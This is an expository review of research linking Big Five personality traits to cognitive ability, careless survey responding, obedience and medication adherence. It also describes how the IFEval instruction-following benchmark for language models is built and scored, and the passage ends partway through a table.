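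But Nilsen and colleagues also distinguish resisting a temptation from planning ahead to avoid it. A student who leaves her phone in another room doesn't need strong inhibition to ignore it. If conscientious people rely on habits like this, they could show strong self-control in daily life but perform about average on an inhibition task, where the experimenter controls the temptations.

### Do less able people become more conscientious?

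Joanna Moutafi and colleagues proposed the compensation hypothesis to explain negative correlations between conscientiousness and reasoning. In a competitive school or workplace, people who reason less well have to work harder and more methodically to keep up. Over time, these habits make them more conscientious. People who reason well can keep up without the extra effort, so they have less reason to change.

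On this account, low fluid ability causes higher conscientiousness. Conscientiousness should then correlate more negatively with reasoning than with knowledge, because hard work can build knowledge. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* (2023) describes one early study that found this pattern and another that found negative correlations with both kinds of ability.

Murray and colleagues (2014) replied that the negative correlation could come from the choice of participants. Many of the studies used university students or managers, who had to perform well to get where they were. This would exclude most people low in both ability and conscientiousness, so the less able participants would tend to be more conscientious.

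Suppose, for example, that ability and conscientiousness are unrelated, and each can be 1, 2 or 3. Each of the nine possible combinations has 100 applicants. A college admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 4, which is 600 of the 900 applicants.

| Ability | Conscientiousness scores among those admitted | Average conscientiousness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
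| 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2.0 |

Among all 900 applicants, the correlation is zero. Among the 600 students, it is −.50. Nobody became more conscientious to make up for anything.

The example exaggerates the likely effect, because real colleges don't select people on these two traits alone. Suppose a university selects by grades, which correlate *a* with ability and *c* with conscientiousness. If all three follow bell-shaped curves and the two traits are unrelated in the population, their correlation among the students admitted is

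r = −*a* × *c* × *k* / √((1 − *a*²*k*)(1 − *c*²*k*))

Here *k* is the share of the variation in grades that selection removes, which is .64 if the university takes the top half and .83 if it takes the top tenth. With *a* = .34 and *c* = .20, the correlation is −.05 for the top half and −.06 for the top tenth. With *a* = .54, the correlations are −.08 and −.10.

Selection by grades could therefore account for the correlation of −.06 in *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities*. One round of selection probably couldn't produce the −.14 for fluid ability, and its effect is far too small to explain the −.32 for order. Repeated selection, first for university and then for a competitive job, could produce a stronger negative correlation.

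### Testing the two explanations

Murray and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in a sample of adolescents and a sample of adults by removing everyone below a certain level of performance and recalculating the correlations. Friedrich and Schütz (2025), in *Changes in conscientiousness during adolescence*, report that most correlations were positive or not significant both before and after this step. Only the correlation for achievement striving among people in major professions became negative.

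Reviewers disagree about this result. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* says Murray and colleagues demonstrated their point, while Friedrich and Schütz think the results count against selection as the explanation. The test provided little evidence that selection produces negative correlations, but the formula above suggests that the effect would be small and easy to miss. The correlations in the full samples are also a problem for the compensation hypothesis, which predicts negative correlations there.

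To separate the explanations, researchers need data collected over time from a sample that was not selected for performance. Friedrich and Schütz used such data from 7,122 students at all types of German school. The students took a matrix test and a perceptual speed test in fifth grade, at about age 10, and again in ninth grade. They rated their own conscientiousness at about ages 12 to 13, 14 to 15 and 18 to 19. The researchers preregistered their analysis, with compensation and selection as competing hypotheses.

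Students who reasoned better in fifth grade gained conscientiousness more slowly between the first and second ratings, with a coefficient of −0.12. The simple correlation between fifth-grade reasoning and conscientiousness went from −0.03 at the first rating to −0.11 at the second. Compensation predicts this pattern, and selection doesn't explain it, because the sample included students at every level of ability.

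The support is limited, however. Reasoning had no effect on the larger rise in conscientiousness in late adolescence, and the correlation had shrunk to −.05 by the last rating. Perceptual speed had an effect only for boys. The effect of reasoning was no longer significant when the team analysed students who left school after ninth or tenth grade separately from those who stayed on. The conscientiousness score used only two items, one about being thorough and one about being lazy, and its reliability was about .5.

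The result may also reflect how students compare themselves with their classmates. German schools sort students into tracks, so students who reason well are mostly in class with other strong students. If they judge their diligence against hard-working classmates, they may rate themselves lower without working any less. The study can't rule this out because it relied on self-ratings.

Research on older people cited by Friedrich and Schütz suggests the opposite. People with higher ability, or smaller declines in it, kept more of their conscientiousness in old age. But poor health can lower both ability and conscientiousness, so this is weak evidence about what happens at school. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* reports that three of four employee samples supported a modified version of compensation, but those correlations could come from how employers select their staff.

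### Who gains most from working hard?

Researchers also use "compensation" for a different idea, that conscientiousness improves the results of less able students more than those of able ones. This could be false even if struggling students work harder out of necessity, because the same work might improve an abler student's results more.

For grades, conscientiousness does seem to help brighter students more. *Predicting School Grades* found that conscientiousness and intelligence strengthened each other's effects in German, mathematics and biology, though not in English. The interaction improved prediction only slightly, explaining an extra 2.2% of the variance in German grades and less than 1% in mathematics and biology. Friedrich and Schütz (2025) count eight studies of such interactions, of which five found the same pattern and three found no interaction. One of the five also found that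 achievement striving helped less able students more, but only among low performers.

Studies using achievement tests mostly find no interaction between conscientiousness and cognitive ability in either direction. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* (2022) found no evidence that conscientiousness changes how much fluid ability helps students improve on tests of school subjects. The paper argues that learning probably requires both traits, in which case a high level of one can't fully replace the other.

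This is a problem for the selection account as well as for Moutafi's. *Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change* (2023) notes that the selection account also assumes people can make up for being low in one trait by being high in the other. The assumption needn't be very strong, because the formula for selection by grades only requires each trait to add something to a student's grades. But if careless students with high ability and diligent students with low ability both did badly, neither group would get in, and selection would no longer produce a negative correlation.

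## Extraversion and agreeableness: averages near zero

Like conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness have average correlations with general mental ability close to zero (−.02 and −.01). *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a 90% confidence interval of −.02 to −.01 for both, based on hundreds of samples for each trait. This rules out an average correlation as large as .05 in the kinds of people psychologists usually test, so a large effect of extraversion in a language model would not match the human average.

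Even with an average near zero, each trait's link to cognitive performance can vary between settings. If extraversion's true correlations follow a bell-shaped curve, its credibility interval implies a correlation above .10 in about one setting in eight and below −.10 in about one in five. For agreeableness, the shares are about one in twelve and one in seven. Conditions in the test room could cause some of this variation, and narrower traits within each broad trait could correlate with performance in opposite directions and cancel out.

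### Do the aspects cancel out?

*Of Anchors & Sails* suggests that agreeableness has a near-zero average partly because compassion and politeness have opposite links with ability. If a broad trait weights two aspects equally, its correlation with ability is

r = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the aspects' correlations with ability and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Aspects with correlations of .10 and −.10 would give exactly zero.

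Politeness and compassion, the two aspects of agreeableness, barely correlate with general mental ability, so there are no large opposite correlations cancelling each other out. The average correlation is .00 for politeness, and −.01 for compassion when Project Talent is excluded.

Cancellation between its two aspects doesn't explain extraversion's average either. Enthusiasm correlates .11 with general ability and assertiveness −.03. If the two aspects correlate .50 with each other, extraversion should correlate about .05 with ability, but the actual average is −.02. Few studies measured both extraversion as a whole and its aspects, so the gap probably comes from differences in the people and questionnaires studied.

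Enthusiasm may be a small but real exception to the near-zero average. The interval for its correlation with general ability is .03 to .18, across 32 samples and 11,760 people. It also correlates .14 with working memory capacity and .19 with quantitative reasoning. Much of the apparent advantage of active and sociable people depends on the Project Talent survey, but these three estimates are based on too few people to include it.

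### Words, ideas and mathematics

Extraverts do slightly better on tests that ask for many words or ideas in a short time. In an ideational fluency test, for example, people might list as many uses for a brick as they can. In a word fluency test, they might list words that begin with a given letter. These are the corrected correlations with extraversion:

| Kind of test | Samples | People | ρ | 80% credibility interval |
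| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval fluency as a whole | 15 | 2,768 | .13 | −.07 to .32 |
| Ideational fluency | 39 | 21,168 | .16 | .05 to .28 |
| Word fluency | 27 | 23,405 | .07 | .03 to .11 |
| Vocabulary | 150 | 108,807 | −.07 | −.17 to .02 |
| Mathematics knowledge | 12 | 77,489 | −.17 | −.20 to −.15 |
| Mathematics achievement | 8 | 14,610 | .00 | −.04 to .04 |

The evidence for a link with extraversion is best for ideational fluency, where the observed correlation is .13. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, people one standard deviation above the mean on extraversion would average about 4 points more than people one standard deviation below it. The advantage doesn't seem to come from knowing more words, because extraverts have, if anything, slightly smaller vocabularies.

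*Personality Traits and Verbal Fluency in 10 Cohorts* (Terracciano and Sutin, 2019) pooled data from more than 90,000 people aged 16 to 101. After adjustment for age, gender and education, extraverts retrieved more words both when naming members of a category and when listing words that start with a given letter. But people low in neuroticism and people high in openness or conscientiousness also retrieved more words, so the advantage isn't specific to extraversion.

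People often take fluency tests aloud in front of an examiner, which may suit those who like talking. *Influence of Personality and Motivation on Oral Presentation Performance* describes a proposal that extraverts speak more fluently because they have better short-term memory, resist stress better and feel less social anxiety. Comparing spoken and written versions of the same test would help show how much the social setting matters.

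Extraversion's correlation of −.17 with mathematics knowledge is less trustworthy than its narrow interval suggests. Two samples, with 71,946 people in total, supply the whole politeness estimate for mathematics knowledge and probably over 90% of the people in the extraversion estimate. Agreeableness and conscientiousness have similar correlations with mathematics knowledge (−.15 and −.17), so something about those samples may have affected several questionnaire scales. Extraversion is unrelated to mathematics achievement, so there is little reason to expect extraverts to do worse at mathematics in general.

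Some smaller studies suggest other exceptions. Johann and Karbach cite three studies in which extraverts did better on working memory tasks, and two that found no link. Stanek and Ones's pooled correlation between extraversion and working memory is only .02, across 35 samples and 16,120 people. Johann and Karbach also cite two studies in which extraverts were worse at switching between tasks, but other studies found no link. Stanek and Ones left switching tasks out of their pool, so their results can't settle that disagreement.

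### The arousal account

The British psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed that introverts have a higher resting level of arousal, or how alert and activated the brain is, than extraverts. People do best at a moderate level, because too little arousal makes them inattentive and too much disrupts their thinking. A quiet room should therefore suit introverts, while noise, caffeine or time pressure should help extraverts and push introverts past their best level. Extraverts should also do worse on monotonous tasks, such as watching a screen for a rare signal.

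Suppose people do best on a test at an arousal level of 5 and lose one point for each step above or below it. In a quiet room, an introvert is at 5 and an extravert is at 3, so the introvert scores two points more. Noise raises both by 2, which puts the introvert at 7 and the extravert at 5, so the extravert scores two points more. A meta-analysis with equal numbers of studies in quiet and noisy rooms would find no link on average, even though extraversion affected scores in both settings.

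The pooled averages can't be used to test this directly, because *Of Anchors & Sails* excluded experiments whose conditions might have changed people's scores. Ordinary test sessions are also hard to classify, since a silent room should favour introverts while a strict time limit should favour extraverts.

In an early experiment, Revelle, Amaral and Turriff (*Introversion/Extraversion, Time Stress, and Caffeine*, 1976) gave students a verbal test like the one used for admission to American graduate schools. Time pressure combined with caffeine lowered introverts' scores and raised extraverts', as the theory predicts.

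In *The Interactive Effect of Personality, Time of Day, and Caffeine* (1980), Revelle and colleagues found that the effect depended more on impulsivity, which some extraversion questionnaires include, than on sociability. In the morning, caffeine helped impulsive people and hindered less impulsive ones, but in the evening it did the opposite. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that extraverts always have lower arousal. It fits better with impulsive people becoming alert later in the day.

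Experiments with noise have had mixed results. *Music Is as Distracting as Noise* (Furnham and Strbac, 2002) tested 38 introverts and 38 extraverts on three tasks in silence, with music and with office noise. Sound harmed introverts' reading comprehension significantly more than extraverts'. Text recall and mental arithmetic showed a nonsignificant trend in the same direction, so a larger study might have found the effect there too. Results on monotonous tasks have also been mixed, and Koelega's 1992 review of them is subtitled "30 years of inconsistencies".

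The experiments make it plausible that conditions matter, but they don't show that resting arousal is the reason. An introvert may find music distracting without being more aroused to begin with. The theory can also fit many results after the fact unless researchers measure arousal and specify the best level for the task in advance.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Extraverts may also work faster on tests and make more mistakes, while introverts work slowly and check their answers. Their total scores could still be the same. An extravert who answers 36 questions and gets 75% right earns 27 points, and so does an introvert who answers 30 and gets 90% right. If the test deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the introvert scores 26.25 and the extravert 24.75. With a very short time limit, the extravert might score higher.

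In the pooled data, extraverts have hardly any advantage on easy tests where speed matters most. Extraversion correlates .04 with perceptual speed, .02 with quick arithmetic and .02 with simple reaction time. A general preference for speed should produce a larger advantage on these tests, so the results count against extraverts being faster at everything. They could still hurry more on difficult problems, where people have to decide when to stop checking.

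Studies that use time pressure can't distinguish this account from the arousal account, because a deadline both raises arousal and rewards fast work. Eysenck also found that extraverts produced word associations more fluently under stress and time pressure than introverts with similar vocabularies, which fits either account. A better test would vary noise and time limits separately and record how many questions people attempt and how many they get wrong, because total scores alone show very little about which account is right.

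### Changes with age, questionnaire and date

Pooled estimates for extraversion have fallen. Ackerman and Heggestad's 1997 meta-analysis found a correlation of .08 with general intelligence. Wolf and Ackerman's 2005 update, *Extraversion and intelligence*, found smaller effects that were still slightly positive overall. Newer studies generally reported lower correlations, and *Heritability of NEO PI-R Extraversion Facets and Their Relationship with IQ* gives Wolf and Ackerman's average for studies after 2000 as −.04.

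The earlier and later averages differ by only .12. Newer studies may use different questionnaires and test people of different ages, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that extraverts have become less able.

The choice of questionnaire matters because extraversion scales measure different traits. One may focus on sociability and cheerfulness, while another includes impulsivity or a taste for adventure. If impulsive people make more careless mistakes, the second could show a negative correlation with ability where the first shows none.

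Both issues arise in the study by Najström and colleagues. Among their 78 younger adults, aged 19 to 49, higher extraversion went with lower IQ (standardized effect −.29, controlling for background and other traits). Older adults showed no such link. The extraversion score included impulsivity and adventure seeking, so a questionnaire about sociability might have given a different result. The sample was also small and unusual, since psychology students recruited the participants and the younger group's average IQ was 117. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.52 to −.06, so the effect could be anywhere from very large to very small.

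Other evidence hints at a similar difference with age. Johann and Karbach cite a study of children aged 8 to 11 in which parents rated those with higher fluid ability as less extraverted. Terracciano and Sutin found a stronger link between extraversion and naming members of a category in older samples. But the first study used parents' ratings and a reasoning test, and the second used a fluency test. To find out whether age itself matters, researchers would have to give the same questionnaire and tests to people of all ages.

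### Politeness, modesty and ability

Some of the narrower traits within agreeableness have slight negative links with ability, although these vary with the test. Politeness here means respecting others and following social rules, so it overlaps with obedience. Tender-mindedness is sympathy and concern for others.

| Trait | Test | Samples | People | ρ | 80% credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
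| Politeness | General mental ability | 15 | 7,747 | .00 | −.10 to .10 |
| Politeness | Induction | 11 | 73,945 | −.12 | −.14 to −.10 |
| Politeness | Mathematics knowledge | 2 | 71,946 | −.16 | −.16 to −.16 |
| Modesty | General mental ability | 21 | 18,561 | −.13 | −.22 to −.03 |
| Modesty | Induction | 35 | 14,262 | −.01 | −.09 to .07 |
| Tender-mindedness | Induction | 62 | 28,968 | −.11 | −.15 to −.08 |

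The negative results for politeness come almost entirely from the two large samples that probably dominate the mathematics estimate for extraversion. These two samples appear to supply about 97% of the people in the induction estimate, with about 2,000 people in the other nine samples. The interval for mathematics knowledge has zero width because the two samples happened to agree, but two samples are too few to show how much the correlation varies elsewhere.

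The evidence for modesty is better, because its link with general ability comes from 21 samples and the interval excludes zero. Its link with ideational fluency is slightly stronger, at −.17, but comes from a single sample of 2,603 people. Modesty is almost unrelated to induction, so modest people don't seem to be worse at reasoning in general.

Agreeable people also have a slight advantage on some memory tests. Agreeableness as a whole correlates .10 with memory span across 52 samples and 49,363 people, with an interval of .04 to .17. This correlation is better supported than any of the negative results for politeness.

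*Of Anchors & Sails* offers several explanations for the negative links:

- Holding back rude or aggressive behaviour takes mental effort, which leaves less for other goals.
- People have limited energy, and those who invest it in intellectual pursuits have less left for politeness.
- Able people can reach their goals without being especially polite or modest.
- Kindness and good manners win social support, which helps people who find complex problems difficult.

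The idea that politeness takes mental effort doesn't explain low test scores very well, because people solving matrix puzzles have no reason to be rude. If agreeable people were constantly using up mental resources, they should have lower working memory capacity, but the correlation between agreeableness and working memory capacity is .00 across 32 samples. Agreeableness correlates −.08 with tests of attentional control, which slightly supports the idea, but that estimate comes from only seven samples and is for agreeableness as a whole, not politeness.

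The other explanations concern how people develop over many years, so researchers can't test them with correlations from a single occasion. The claim that able people need politeness less resembles the compensation hypothesis for conscientiousness. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether more able children become less polite as they grow up. Stanek and Ones expected politeness to correlate negatively with most abilities, but its correlation with general ability was .00.

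A simpler explanation for modesty's negative correlation with cognitive ability may be that it partly reflects people's knowledge of their own ability, much as some openness items do. The IPIP's modesty scale includes "Consider myself an average person" and, scored in reverse, "Know the answers to many questions". Someone with a high IQ who answers these accurately will get a lower modesty score.

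## Which people follow instructions accurately

Instruction following is a standard measure of language models, but psychologists have no standard test of it for people. They have separately studied keeping an instruction in mind, reading or hearing it properly, and being willing to carry it out. Among personality traits, the evidence best supports conscientiousness as a predictor of how accurately people follow instructions, mostly because of research on care and willingness.

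### Holding instructions in mind

In a typical memory experiment, an examiner reads out a sequence of actions and the participant carries them out in order. Susan Gathercole and colleagues did this in 2008 with five- and six-year-olds and classroom objects. A child might have to pick up a blue ruler and put it in a red box, and the examiner can make the task harder by adding objects and actions.

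Children with better working memory followed instructions more accurately. *Following instructions in a virtual school* explains that people need to remember the details of an instruction until they have acted on them. For example, a child may have to remember a red box while looking for a blue ruler.

The children also did better when they carried out the instructions than when they repeated them aloud, and many later experiments have found the same advantage. One explanation is that people who expect to act both plan the movements and remember the words.

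These experiments are mainly about memory, so any link with personality has to be inferred from how traits relate to working memory. Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, correlates .15 with working memory capacity. If working memory correlates .50 with accuracy on spoken instructions, and need for cognition is related to accuracy only through working memory, then need for cognition would correlate .15 × .50 = .075 with accuracy. A study would need about 700 people to distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

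The same calculation gives about −.05 for general anxiety and close to zero for extraversion and agreeableness. Fleming and colleagues found no link between conscientiousness and working-memory updating, so there is little reason to expect conscientious people to remember instructions better.

### Reading with care

Research on surveys provides more direct evidence about personality, because some people fill in questionnaires without reading them. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show clear carelessness. They describe several ways to detect it:

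- **Bogus items** have an obvious answer. Anyone who agrees with "I work 14 months in a year" probably hasn't read it.
- **Instructed items** tell people what to answer, as in "For this item, please select slightly agree".
- **Response times** show who is rushing. A common rule flags anyone who spends less than 40 seconds on a page of 20 items.
- **Response patterns** show who gives the same answer many times in a row, even when the items are about different things.

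Instructed items are the closest thing in human research to a test of following written instructions. They are so easy that failing one is very weak evidence of low ability.

A single attention-check item misses some careless people. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a questionnaire with one item that told them to choose "Neutral", and 11% did not. If careless students picked at random from the five options, one in five of them would have passed by luck, and the true rate of carelessness would be about 14%. It could be higher still, because "Neutral" was the middle option, and some careless students might have ticked the middle option for every item.

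### Which traits go with careless answers

Agreeable people were less careless in all three of the main personality studies reviewed in *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Results for other traits varied. Maniaci and Rogge found less carelessness among people high in conscientiousness and openness, while Meade and colleagues found less among people low in neuroticism.

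Both of those studies used self-reported personality, which is a problem because careless people also fill in the personality questionnaire carelessly. Bowling and colleagues explain that careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Most people rate themselves well above the middle on conscientiousness, so someone who ticks the middle throughout will look unusually low in it.

Careless answering alone could produce a substantial correlation between carelessness and measured conscientiousness. Suppose careful people average 5.5 on a seven-point conscientiousness scale, and the 10% who are careless average 4 only because they aren't reading the items. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation will be about −.41, even if the two groups are equally conscientious. The real distortion is probably smaller, because many people are careless for only part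 of a questionnaire.

Asking someone else to rate the participant's personality avoids the problem. Nathan Bowling and colleagues did this in a 2016 study, *Who Cares and Who Is Careless?*, using ratings by acquaintances. Participants gave fewer careless answers if their acquaintances rated them as more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted or emotionally stable. These four links are therefore more credible than the one for openness, which comes from self-reports. But a sample of 288 American psychology students showed little evidence that any of the five traits was related to carelessness.

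Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, give a better idea of the size of the effect. They used two British surveys, of 36,817 and about 25,000 people, and looked for people who very often chose the middle option, gave the same answer to neighbouring questions or said "don't know". They tested only conscientiousness and agreeableness, because they saw no clear reason for the other three traits to matter.

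People high in either trait were less likely to be among the 10% who chose the middle option most often. In the larger survey, the probability was about 12% for people who scored near the bottom on either trait and 6% for people who scored near the top. The links with repeated answers were weaker in that survey, and neither trait clearly predicted "don't know" answers once the researchers controlled for background and political interest.

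Sturgis and Brunton-Smith call the effects large, but the corresponding correlations are tiny. An extra point on the seven-point conscientiousness scale lowered the probability of being in that top 10% by 1.3 percentage points, and an extra point of agreeableness lowered it by 1.5. If trait scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the correlations are roughly

−.013 / √(.10 × .90) ≈ −.04 for conscientiousness and −.015 / .30 = −.05 for agreeableness

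Splitting people into the top tenth and everyone else loses information. If carelessness is a matter of degree, the correlations would be nearer −.07 and −.09. Careless answers to the personality items could still explain part of these correlations. The researchers argue that the effects are probably causal, because an unmeasured influence as strong as cognitive ability wouldn't remove them, but their analysis doesn't account for those careless answers.

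### Ability, speed and distorted scores

It is less clear whether able people are more careful. In the larger British survey, people with higher cognitive ability gave fewer answers of all three suspicious kinds. But *Further Support for the Non-Randomness of Careless Responding* (Mazza and Arthur, 2024), a study of 150 Texas students, found that more able students were more careless. The sample was small, but it also showed less carelessness among conscientious and agreeable students.

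How researchers measure carelessness may explain some of the disagreement. Kuang and colleagues studied about 24,000 Chinese students and counted any answer given in under two seconds as careless. Students on master's courses appeared more careless than those on shorter associate-degree courses, but some of the master's students may have read faster.

Carelessness also makes personality scales less reliable. In an experiment reported in *Careless responding detection revisited*, researchers told 121 people to answer a Big Five questionnaire carelessly. Reliability fell from .91 to .41 for the conscientiousness scale and from .90 to .08 for the extraversion scale. People who are careless of their own accord may answer less randomly than people told to be careless.

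*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results* notes that careless participants who answer at random weaken correlations between items, while those who give the same answer to every item can strengthen them. Carelessness can also create a correlation between questionnaire and ability test scores. If 10% of participants rush through both, and rushing lowers their scores on each by one standard deviation, the two sets of scores will correlate at about .08 even if the trait and the ability are unrelated.

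Removing careless people doesn't fully solve the problem, because it disproportionately removes people low in conscientiousness and agreeableness. *Careless response and attrition as sources of bias in online survey assessments* found that 23% of participants were careless and 11% dropped out midway. In its simulations, losing these people usually changed correlations modestly, but by as much as .15 in some situations.

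### Willingness to obey

Someone can understand an instruction and still refuse to follow it. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s tested willingness to obey by ordering participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) used a version staged as a television game show in France.

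Participants asked a contestant 27 questions and gave a stronger shock after each wrong answer, from 20 volts up to 460. The contestant was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If participants hesitated, the host urged them to continue, up to five times. About eight months later, researchers phoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 people answered a Big Five questionnaire. These are the correlations with the strongest shock each person gave:

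| Trait | Correlation with obedience | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | .34 | .11 to .54 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .03 to .47 |
| Neuroticism | .08 | −.15 to .30 |
| Extraversion | .03 | −.22 to .29 |
| Openness | −.03 | −.26 to .21 |

Bègue and colleagues had predicted the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness, so those links are less likely to be due to chance. But both intervals are wide. Judging by the obedience rates, only about 16 of the 69 people in the three combined conditions stopped early, so the correlations depend heavily on those few. The study also couldn't rule out modest links for the other three traits.

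Other experiments give less support. Bègue and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which no standard personality measure distinguished people who obeyed an unethical request from those who didn't. They also cite an earlier Milgram-style experiment that found no link between extraversion and obedience.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to harmless instructions. An agreeable participant in the game show had reasons both to please the host and to spare the contestant, but a request to write a short paragraph has no victim. Agreeableness is also linked to obedience partly by definition, because a widely used version of the Big Five includes compliance as one of its facets.

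### Taking medicine as prescribed

Taking medicine as prescribed is an everyday form of following instructions. *Personality and unachieved treatment goals related to poor adherence to asthma medication* found that, among 104 people with asthma, poor medication routines correlated −.31 with conscientiousness and .32 with neuroticism. The other three traits showed no link.

Most of the other evidence on conscientiousness agrees. In *Association between the Big Five personality traits and medication adherence*, Adachi, Tsunekawa and Tanimura (2022) found that the more conscientious of 128 heart patients in Japan followed their prescriptions better. *Impact of Patient Personality on Adherence to Oral Anticancer Medications* found that more conscientious patients were also more willing to look for information about their medicines. A large study of psychiatric patients, *Medication Adherence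 in a Cross-Diagnostic Sample of Patients*, found a positive link between conscientiousness and adherence whatever the patient's diagnosis.

*Neuroticism and Conscientiousness Moderate the Effect of Oral Medication Beliefs on Adherence* reports an exception. Psychiatric patients who thought their treatment was necessary took it more reliably, but higher conscientiousness and higher neuroticism both went with lower adherence once the analysis accounted for how these traits interacted with patients' beliefs about medicines. Perhaps a conscientious patient who doubts a drug is more likely to act on those doubts.

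These studies are also hard to compare. *Personality traits favourable for non-adherence to treatment* notes that "adherence" sometimes means taking pills and sometimes includes diet or exercise. In the asthma study, patients described both their personality and their routines, so people who like to see themselves as organized may have given flattering answers to both. Patients can also miss a dose because of forgetting, side effects or cost, which have little to do with obedience.

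### What IFEval measures

Chen and colleagues tested instruction following in language models with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The test has 541 prompts, each with at least one demand that a simple computer program can check. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words.

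The 25 types of demand include using a keyword a set number of times, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random demands to each basic request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. The program checks only the demands, so a wrong answer about the ice rink would pass if it was short enough.

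Accuracy can mean the share of individual demands that a model meets or the share of prompts in which it meets every demand. The second standard is harder to meet. If a model meets each demand 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all the demands in a prompt with three only about 59% of the time (0.84³).

There is also a strict score and a loose one. If a prompt requires a particular closing sentence and the model puts it in bold, the strict check may fail the answer because of the formatting marks. The loose check repeats the test after removing such marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. It accepts some good answers that the strict check rejects, but it can also pass bad ones, such as an overlong answer that meets the word limit only without its first line.

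### Human counterparts to IFEval's demands

Some of IFEval's demands resemble things that psychologists have studied in people, but the match is often loose:

| Demand in IFEval | What a person would need | Nearest human measure | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a listed option, or end with an exact phrase | Careful reading | Instructed items in surveys | Close |
| Meet two or three demands at once | Memory, or rereading the prompt | Spoken instructions | Partial |
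| Use no commas or no capital letters | Overriding a writing habit | Inhibition tasks | Loose |
| Write a set number of sentences, or use a letter a set number of times | Counting while writing | Working-memory updating | Loose |
| Reply in a given language or in JSON, a data format for software | Knowing the language or format | Knowledge tests | None for following instructions |

Memory for spoken instructions is only a partial match for what IFEval measures, because IFEval prompts are written and stay available while the model answers. Obedience experiments are an even poorer match, because IFEval's demands are harmless and a person would have little reason to resist them.

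Most adults who know the language and format could meet these demands if they took the time to count the words, notice a stray comma and correct the draft. A human version of IFEval would therefore probably measure care more than ability. A model that writes its answer in one pass can't go back and correct it, so it may miss a word count for reasons unrelated to care.

Newer tests for models correspond to different human tasks. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes several that use more varied and complicated combinations of demands. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against habits they learned in training. The nearest equivalent in people is overriding an automatic response, which inhibition tasks measure, and conscientiousness has no clear link with performance on those tasks. A prediction that holds for IFEval may therefore not hold for *Inverse IFEval*.

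### Predictions for each trait

The human record supports predictions of different strength about who would do better on a test like IFEval:

| Trait | Memory | Care | Willingness | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | No clear link | Positive | Mostly positive | High scorers do slightly better |
| Agreeableness | Near zero | Positive | Positive in one obedience study | High scorers may do slightly better |
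| Neuroticism | Slightly negative | Negative in some studies | Mixed | Low scorers may do slightly better |
| Extraversion | Near zero | Positive in one study | No consistent link | None |
| Openness | Slightly positive for its intellectual side | Positive in one self-report study | No clear link | None |

Conscientiousness has the strongest evidence for predicting how accurately people follow instructions, because that evidence covers different kinds of behaviour and includes acquaintances' ratings that link the trait to care. Its link with grades also supports this prediction, since coursework involves following many instructions over months. The evidence for agreeableness relies more on surveys, and the evidence for neuroticism relies partly on patients' reports about their own medicine.

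Openness has the highest correlation with general mental ability, but it gives no basis for predicting performance on IFEval. IFEval's instructions are mostly easy to understand, and the evidence conflicts on whether more able people are more careful. Openness might help with long spoken instructions, where memory matters more.

Even for conscientiousness, the evidence lets us predict which group should do better, but not by how much. To convert a correlation into percentage points on IFEval, we would need to know how much people's IFEval scores vary, and the human studies used other tasks. The predictions also cover only the difference between people who score high and low on a trait, so they give no reason to expect every personality setting to raise a model's score, as all ten did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

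## Whether changing a trait would change performance

Most of the human evidence so far comes from comparing different people. Open people average higher scores on ability tests than less open people, but someone who became more open might not score higher. The two groups also differ in genes, schooling and reading habits, and becoming more open would leave most of those differences in place.

### Four explanations for one correlation

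A trait and a test score can correlate for at least four reasons, which imply different results if someone's trait changed:

| Reason | Example | Effect of raising the trait | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trait affects performance | Curious people read more and learn more words | Scores rise, perhaps only after years | A programme that raises the trait also raises later scores |
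| Performance affects the trait | People who solve problems easily come to enjoy them | None | Training that improves performance also raises the trait |
| Something else affects both | A good school encourages curiosity and teaches vocabulary | None | The link disappears among people with the same schooling |
| Selection | A university admits people who are strong in either | None | The link appears only among those admitted |

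Several of these explanations can be true at once. The corrected correlation between openness and general mental ability is .26. If all of it came from openness improving ability, raising someone's openness by one standard deviation would add about 4 IQ points. If only half did, and the rest came from schooling, the gain would be about 2 points.

Random assignment is the best way to separate the explanations. If a coin toss decides who joins a programme that makes people more open, any later difference in scores beyond chance must come from the programme. Repeated measurements are next best because they show whether the trait or the score changed first, but something unmeasured can still cause both changes. The studies that followed students' curiosity and ability over time have this weakness, and their results conflict.

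### Differences between people and changes within a person

A trait and a score can correlate positively across people but negatively within every one of them. Suppose three people rate their curiosity and take a dull arithmetic test on three days:

| Person | Day 1: curiosity, score | Day 2: curiosity, score | Day 3: curiosity, score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
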